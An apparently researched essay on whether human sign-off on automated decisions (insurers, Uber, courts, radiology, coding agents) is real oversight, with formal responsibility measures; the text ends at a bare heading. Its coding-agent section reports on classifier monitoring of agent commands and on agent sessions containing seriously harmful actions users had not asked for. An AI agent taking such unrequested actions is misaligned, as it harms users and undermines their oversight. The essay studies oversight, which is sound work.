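Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Without an exception, such decisions are unlawful even if nobody complains.

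This gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Under European regulators' guidelines, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". If our insurer were in the EU and its clerk's approval were nominal, its refusals would probably count as solely automated. Because the claims contain health data, a contract with the patient would not be enough to make the refusals lawful. The insurer would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

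A decision can also happen before the output reaches the organisation that formally makes it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the details of the calculation secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

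The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with insufficient scores. The Court of Justice concluded that if a score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the law would have a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The patient who phones our insurer's clerk has much the same problem.

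As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. Banks refuse almost everyone with a low score, but that alone, like a low override rate, doesn't show that the score decided the outcome, since careful loan officers might have agreed with it each time. The German court also assumed in its question that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, which is a claim about why the lender refuses. The result might well be different for a bank whose staff really assessed each application.

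In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, software flagged possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision under internal rules that required them to consider other facts too. But Uber didn't explain how the staff had influenced the result, and the court held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. It accepted that there had been human intervention for the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

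According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples of staff talking to a driver whose account had been temporarily blocked and deciding the case on that basis. The court came close to asking whether the human stage ever changed anything, and it put the burden of proof on the company, which has the records. An interview is imperfect evidence that a person decided, since a reviewer can hold one with their mind already made up, and a careful reviewer may be able to clear a driver from the documents alone. But an interview gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have.

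On the same day, the court ruled on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how it allocated rides. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings* says the two sets of rulings recognised drivers' right to meaningful information about the logic of automated systems, including those for matching, fraud detection and pricing. Without this information, a driver can hardly tell whether a human reviewer could have noticed a mistake.

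In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million over separate complaints about incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. This case is simpler than a nominal approval, where a person can be identified as the approver. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, and it has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) recorded in October that there was no final court decision.

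Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise among the member states had apparently dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states were still negotiating the GDPR parts of the package in April 2026.

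### Britain and California

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a nominal approval is not enough to make it a human decision. Anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people can contest them and get a human to intervene, so organisations in Britain have less reason to pretend that a person decided.

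In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted a more detailed definition of human involvement, in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. The person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements closely match competence, information and freedom to refuse. They don't include time, though a reviewer could hardly analyse a forty-page file in 96 seconds.

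### Refusals by health insurers

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, our clerk would finish the day's work in six minutes. Cigna's software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis under the company's rules, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

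The doctors' time totals 100 hours, so even if they had spent two minutes on some claims and none on the others, they could have reviewed only 1% of them. These doctors were presumably competent and may have been free to refuse, but almost none of their signatures can have been decisions. Cigna replied that the system merely checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures. If so, the people who wrote the matching rules decided most of these claims. That may be a reasonable way to handle cheap tests, but then a doctor's signature misleads patients about who decided.

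The dispute over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, is more about whether employees were free to reject its estimates. STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the program's prediction. An employee with such a target could read a patient's whole file and still have almost nothing to decide. UnitedHealth says the program only guides its staff and doesn't make coverage decisions.

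Patients and their families sued in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that very few patients appeal refusals, but that more than 90% of the refusals they do appeal are overturned. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so this figure doesn't measure how often the program is wrong. An override rate has much the same problem. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue those for breach of contract and of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so who actually decided may be a question of contract law.

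California's SB 1120, a health insurance law in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. It sets no minimum time for this review. An insurer might therefore try to comply by having a doctor sign denials as quickly as Cigna's doctors did, but its time logs would be good evidence that the doctor had not considered the patient's history.

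## How people behave when they approve machine output

In many experiments since the 1990s, people approving machine output have let through errors they had the information to catch. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow machine output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The insurer's clerk makes an error of commission by signing a wrongful refusal, and would make an error of omission by paying a forged bill the software hadn't flagged.

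### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights, in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were.

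Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

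Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this, because on average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently know that a machine makes mistakes and still not check it on a given occasion.

Students who had the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, because its help on the 88 ordinary events outweighed the harm on the other 12. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have good reason to keep such an aid, but it wouldn't learn that its staff had largely stopped catching the aid's mistakes.

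Professional pilots did no better in a related experiment, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers reminded the pilots of five signs of an engine fire besides a fire message. Nearly all of them then shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

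Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. If memory works this way, a clerk who sincerely reports having checked a file may not have done so, and an investigator should trust the time logs over the clerk's account. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this.

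### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Radiologists have the training to overrule a machine, and they have the scan in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

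| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists read no mammograms without suggestions, so differences between the mammograms may explain some of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions. The drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers is probably too large to explain that way. The suggestions were also wrong more often than buyers of such a system would accept, although this should have made the radiologists more suspicious of them.

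AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these cases for less time and with fewer fixations. So they missed cancers partly because they gathered less evidence, not only because they weighed the evidence and then deferred to the machine.

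A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 suggests that training in how AI fails doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

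The scores cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with flawed advice, the doctors lost about 28 points on those. They had 12.5 minutes per case, so time pressure like the clerk's can't be the main explanation. But the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so we can't tell from it whether these doctors would have done better alone.

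Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared doctors with and without AI. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer from a language model called CORA, with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

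In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor had been right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. When they thought that at least one of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, they kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they didn't. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it in the sources, so we can't be sure that the citations caused the difference.

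By the standard of the previous section, most of these doctors were making real decisions. They had formed a view, and they kept or changed it depending on what they thought of the evidence. Unlike a clerk who signs without looking, a doctor persuaded by a misleading citation has made a decision, though a bad one.

### Recruiters and judges

In hiring, the approver may have no clear error to catch, because each choice looks reasonable by itself. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people without AI help selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. An employer's records would show a human choosing in every case, and nobody reviewing a single file would see that the preference came from the software.

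Judges seem less easily led. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, cites a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, including cases where they would have made the same decision without it. Several other studies in the review found that officials often overrule such recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions Stevenson's work on Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

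A judge who overrules an algorithm has made the decision, but it may not be a good one. In sentencing research described in the review, a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and being Black was associated with a longer sentence. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. A court that wanted more overrides would therefore have to consider which judges were overriding the algorithm and on what grounds.

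### Approving what coding agents do

The largest body of data on approvals comes from software development. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. When manual approval is on, it asks before running a command, much as the insurer's system waits for the clerk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. When the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39% of the plans.

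Most commands are harmless, so people could be reading them all and still approve 97%. To check, Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one ordinary request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, and the insurer's clerk reaches the fiftieth claim after 80 minutes.

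Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) takes over the approvals. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers had blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116), so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to just 89.6%. Ghanem warns about this kind of correlation, in which cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reviewer.

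Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are less conclusive. Among sessions its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But the people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

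Many users had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. This may be sensible when an agent's mistakes are usually reversible, but it would be a poor way to supervise refusals of medical care.

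The change also affects who decides and what they decide on. A user who turns off the approval requests makes one decision about a whole class of future actions, so it makes little sense to ask whether they decided on any particular command. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise, so Anthropic has made most of that decision for users who never change the setting.

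People who carefully review one kind of machine output don't always carefully review another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the risk evidently doesn't ensure close review. The participants were volunteers describing their own behavior, and they may have overstated their care. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking research that found a gap between how developers intend to review AI-written code and how they actually review it.

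### Which remedies work

Having the machine explain its output may not help the approver see when its reasoning is bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that a convincing but wrong explanation can make things worse.

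Other designs try to make people think before they accept the advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) calls these "cognitive forcing functions". In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them: people had to request the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer first. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. At the insurer, a forced delay of thirty seconds per claim would take up two and a half hours of the clerk's day, which the clerk would have to make up elsewhere if the quota stayed the same.

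A good reason to decide before seeing the advice is that, as Ghanem points out, a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and in 17 of the 48 cases they still gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, though neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. A more certain benefit of answering first is the record it leaves. If the clerk had to enter "pay" or "refuse" before the recommendation appeared, the insurer could see how often the recommendation changed the clerk's mind and in which direction.

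Telling people they are accountable seems to do little. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this came from a post hoc analysis. Conscientious people may be more likely to feel accountable, to double-check and to avoid errors.

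Planting errors is a well-established way to measure reviewers, but these experiments don't show whether a steady supply of them also keeps reviewers alert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases where the output is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers when managers measure throughput. Protecting careers in this way would at least remove a reason for the clerk to agree with the system.

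It may help more to ask for fewer, more consequential approvals. Users who approve almost every command reject 39% of plans. Some probably do so because they have changed their minds about what they want, but they have still exercised judgment over the plan. The insurer might let the software pay simple claims by itself and have clerks spend the time saved on proposed refusals.

All of this evidence is limited because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A design that helps volunteers during an hour-long study may not help a clerk in the third year of the job.

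### Green's criticism of oversight policies

If reviewers are this unreliable, laws that depend on them may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial systems, because an agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. They also let agencies and vendors avoid accountability by blaming that person.

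Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human review works. The public would then examine the justification and decide whether to approve it through a democratic process. Under this proposal, the insurer would have to show, before sending its first refusal, that clerks with 96 seconds per claim catch wrongful refusals.

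Green's experimental work partly supports him. *Man and machine* summarises a 2019 study in which he and Yiling Chen asked people to predict risk, with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made their predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own. A human check that makes the result less accurate is hard to defend as a safeguard, unless the person contributes something the accuracy measure leaves out.

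Good evidence shows that people sometimes contribute something to AI-assisted decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field trial with child protection workers in one US county. Teams of about five met each weekday morning and had a few minutes per family to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 reports, the team could consult an algorithm that scored the child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20. The workers were free to ignore the score.

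The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, but they didn't follow it mechanically, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Even so, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, with no increase in the total number of investigations. Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm without humans, for legal and practical reasons, but they estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Their analysis of the teams' notes suggests that the score drew attention to things it didn't measure, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

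These workers had a few minutes per family, not much more than the insurer's clerk has per claim. But they knew what the caller had just reported, while the algorithm relied on past records. They also discussed each case with colleagues. And a risk score of 14 isn't a recommendation about whether to investigate, so the team had to decide that itself. Green could accept all of this, because he thinks agencies should have to produce this kind of trial. The result is evidence against the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't support a policy that merely requires someone to approve the output.

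*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI output and harmed the diagnosis, on a strict definition, in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so about one in ten of its errors led to harm. That is far better than the radiologists' performance in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but the low overall figure is due more to the software's accuracy than to the pathologists' vigilance.

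### Whether approvers feel responsible

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that using AI weakens people's sense of responsibility for the results. In one of the studies behind it, drivers of self-driving vehicles said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. Skitka's suggested explanation for the earlier cockpit results, reported in Aviation Today, would apply here too. People make less effort when they share a task with others, and they may treat a computer as one of the group.

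People who feel less responsible when a system helps them decide may be right, however. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The experiments compared how responsible people felt with how much they had actually contributed, measured by how far the system's output determined their choices. A model predicted people's actual contribution from their own ability and the system's, and its predictions also correlated strongly with how responsible they felt. When the system was much better than the person, the person had little real influence, even if the decision was formally theirs.

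The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a very good system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was good for the results. If an employer tries to make such people feel more responsible, they might override the system more often and make worse decisions.

The insurer's clerk who says "the computer decided" may therefore be right. The clerk still has a duty to check the output if they have the time and knowledge to do it. But Douer and Meyer's results suggest that the insurer would have to let the clerk contribute more before it could expect the clerk to feel, accurately, that they made the decision.

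## Measuring the human share of a decision

An insurer can measure how much its clerk contributes in at least two ways. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures how much uncertainty about the outcomes remains once we know what the machine did, averaged over many cases. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures how close a single outcome came to depending on one person. A clerk who signs everything scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure and 1, the maximum, on Chockler and Halpern's.

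### Uncertainty and the human share

Douer and Meyer use entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If something with probability p happens, its surprise is log₂(1/p), measured in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. An event with a probability of 2% has a surprise of 5.64 bits, and one with a probability of 98% has only 0.03. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

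H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

A fair coin therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Let Z be what finally happens to a claim, "pay" or "refuse". H(Z | machine) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows everything the machine measured, calculated and recommended. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

The model has no other source of noise, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The human share is 0 if the machine's output always determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of that output.

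Suppose the insurer's software recommends paying half of the claims and refusing the other half, and the clerk reverses 2% of each kind at random. Half of all claims still end in payment, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the outcome matches it with a probability of 98%, so

H(Z | machine) = 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.14 bit

The clerk's share is about 14%, although the clerk reverses only six of the 300 recommendations, or 2%. The share rises steeply at first because rare reversals are surprising. It would be 47% if the clerk reversed 10% of the recommendations, and 100% if the clerk reversed half.

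A designer can also predict the share before anyone uses the system from how well the person and the machine can each tell the two kinds of case apart (their sensitivity). The prediction assumes the person is rational and knows how accurate the machine is. In Douer and Meyer's main example, the person's share is below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero if more than three times as sensitive.

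The predicted share can be the same whether a person has to authorise each action (in the loop) or can only stop it (on the loop), because the person has the same information in both cases. Douer and Meyer conclude that this difference may matter less than people think. But their model doesn't account for time. A clerk who had 96 seconds to stop each refusal, and whose silence counted as consent, would probably stop fewer of them.

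### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments that simulated a factory inspection. Students saw a rectangle and decided whether it was an intact item, which was typically shorter, or a defective one, which was typically longer. The two groups overlapped in length, so even a careful participant would sometimes be wrong. A red or green square showed an automated system's verdict. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

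In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with both a weak and a strong system. Half of the students saw groups that overlapped heavily, which made these students weak inspectors.

| Inspector | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak inspectors who used the strong system would have done better if they had ignored the rectangle and followed the colour, so a larger human share isn't always desirable.

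In the second experiment, another 30 students, all weak inspectors, used two strong systems. One gave the two kinds of error the same relative weight as the students did, and their measured share of the decision was 43%. The other favoured catching defects so heavily that it flagged 65% of intact items, and the students' share rose to 85%. The model had predicted 12% and 73%. An insurer whose software tends to refuse claims should therefore expect clerks who care more about patients to overrule it more often, even if the software is better than they are at telling good claims from bad.

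Predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98 across the six conditions. The model evidently ranks situations well, but it predicted the actual figures less accurately, since the measured shares ranged from 43% to 85% and the predicted ones from 12% to 87%.

The responsibility that students reported in a questionnaire had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured share. But further analysis suggested that their feelings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If that is right, a clerk who overrates the software may feel less responsible than the records would justify. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, which a clerk almost never does.

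### An operator who was right to comply

A person's share of a decision can be zero even if they did nothing wrong. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory where sensors report when a milk container is empty and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports that a container is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk still inside.

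A mistaken flush costs 5,040 shekels on average. Leaving the control room and climbing a ladder to check costs 750 shekels if the container is empty. But 99.975% of alerts are correct. Even when the operator suspects there is still milk, the chance that the container is empty is 99.8%, so the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing. The best policy is to comply every time, and an operator who follows it has a zero share of the decision.

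The researchers then described an accident to five people at the factory. In the story, an operator complied with a false alert on a busy morning, and the factory lost about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor.

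Five people are too few to show how managers in general think. The supervisor also had a reasonable point, because in the story the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation compares flushing only with climbing the ladder, and calling would have been much easier. A human share of zero can therefore depend on which options the modeller includes.

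### Whether the outcome depended on one person

Chockler and Halpern start from the familiar idea that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This idea has trouble with an election that someone wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so it seems that nobody's vote caused it. They therefore allow us to imagine other changes first. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on a person's act, that person's degree of responsibility is

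1 / (k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner. So k is 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, k would be 0 for the six winning voters, and each would have a degree of 1. The five losing voters would have a degree of 0, because their votes didn't cause the result. These degrees are not shares, because six people can each have a degree of 1 for the same result.

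The insurer's refusals take effect only if the clerk signs. If the clerk had refused to sign, the patient would not have received the letter, so k is 0 and the clerk's degree is 1, whether or not the clerk read the file. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the similar point about the law that a person can be a necessary link in a chain of decisions and still provide no meaningful oversight.

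The clerk whose supervisor stood ready to overrule her also has a degree of 1. The supervisor didn't intervene, and if we hold that fixed, the refusal depends on the clerk's signature. This fits the earlier judgment that the clerk was responsible even though the patient would have been refused anyway.

The effect of adding approvers depends on the approval rule. If two clerks must both sign, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either signature is enough and both sign, each has a degree of 1/2. In a committee of five that decides by majority, a unanimous vote gives each member 1/3. An organisation could therefore reduce everyone's degree by collecting signatures it doesn't need. Chockler and Halpern point out that under American tort law, by contrast, a defendant's responsibility often doesn't shrink just because someone else also caused the injury.

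Some evidence suggests that the measure matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted their judgments better than a simple test of whether each player had changed the outcome.

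### What the approver believed

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the average of their degrees of responsibility in all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But none of them knows who has the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

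Judging each signature separately can make a bad way of working look almost blameless. Suppose the clerk believes that one recommended refusal in 100 is wrong. The clerk's degree of blame for a wrongful refusal is then only 1% for each one signed unread. But if half of the day's 300 claims are refusals and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 150 is wrong is about 78%. If we treat signing the whole batch as one act, the clerk's degree of blame for sending out at least one wrongful refusal is also about 78%.

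A clerk who believed that the software never made mistakes would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow blame to be calculated from what someone should have believed instead. They imagine a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, although this is well documented. The doctor's degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 given the doctor's own beliefs, but high given those a competent doctor would have had. A court would have to choose which beliefs to use, because the formula doesn't specify them, and most of the argument would probably be about that choice.

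### Clerks the measures can't tell apart

Suppose again that the software recommends payment and refusal equally often. The table shows how six clerks would score, with the degree of responsibility calculated for any refusal the clerk signed.

| Clerk | Entropy share | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 0% | 1 |
| Reads every file and rightly agrees each time | 0% | 1 |
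| Reads every file and corrects the 2% of recommendations that are wrong | 14% | 1 |
| Reverses 2% at random | 14% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin for each claim | 100% | 1 |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0% | 1 |

For the third clerk, the errors are spread evenly between payments and refusals.

Entropy measures unpredictability, which can come from sources other than good judgment. The coin-tosser, who ignores both the software and the patient, gets the maximum score. A clerk who refused every claim, whatever the software recommended, would have no score, because both entropies would be 0.

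The important question is what the careful clerk who always agreed would have done if the software had been wrong, and planted errors are a better way to find out than either measure. A defender of the entropy measure could reply that she contributed nothing, since the patients would have received the same letters without her. That is true of those letters, but a lifeguard who watches the water all summer while nobody gets into difficulty has also changed nothing, and we would still distinguish her from one who was asleep.

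Chockler and Halpern's measure has the opposite weakness. It doesn't distinguish between these clerks, because each could have withheld the signature. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. That name suits the clerk's signature, which was critical even if nobody used judgment in giving it.

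### When refusing is costly

The counterfactual measure also ignores how hard it would have been to refuse. A clerk who would lose the job for slowing down has the same degree as one who could have refused at no cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, deal with this by comparing what someone did with each alternative:

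blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the person believed the bad outcome was under their choice than under the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person, or zero if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The person's overall score is their highest score against any alternative. According to *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), costs can include mental effort, time, emotional strain and the consequences of acting.

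Suppose the clerk notices a warning sign on a claim and thinks that signing it unread has a 50% chance of causing a wrongful refusal. Reading the file would remove the risk, so δ is 0.5. If N is 100 and the risk of being fired adds 80 to the cost of reading, the clerk's blameworthiness is 0.5 × 20/100, or 0.1. With a lower quota, the added cost might be only 10, and the clerk's blameworthiness would rise to 0.45.

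This is a clear improvement because the insurer's quota now affects the result. But if N were 1,000 instead of 100, the clerk under the higher quota would score 0.46, even though the facts would be the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. The formula can show what two people disagree about, such as how far fear of dismissal should excuse someone, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

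### One past decision

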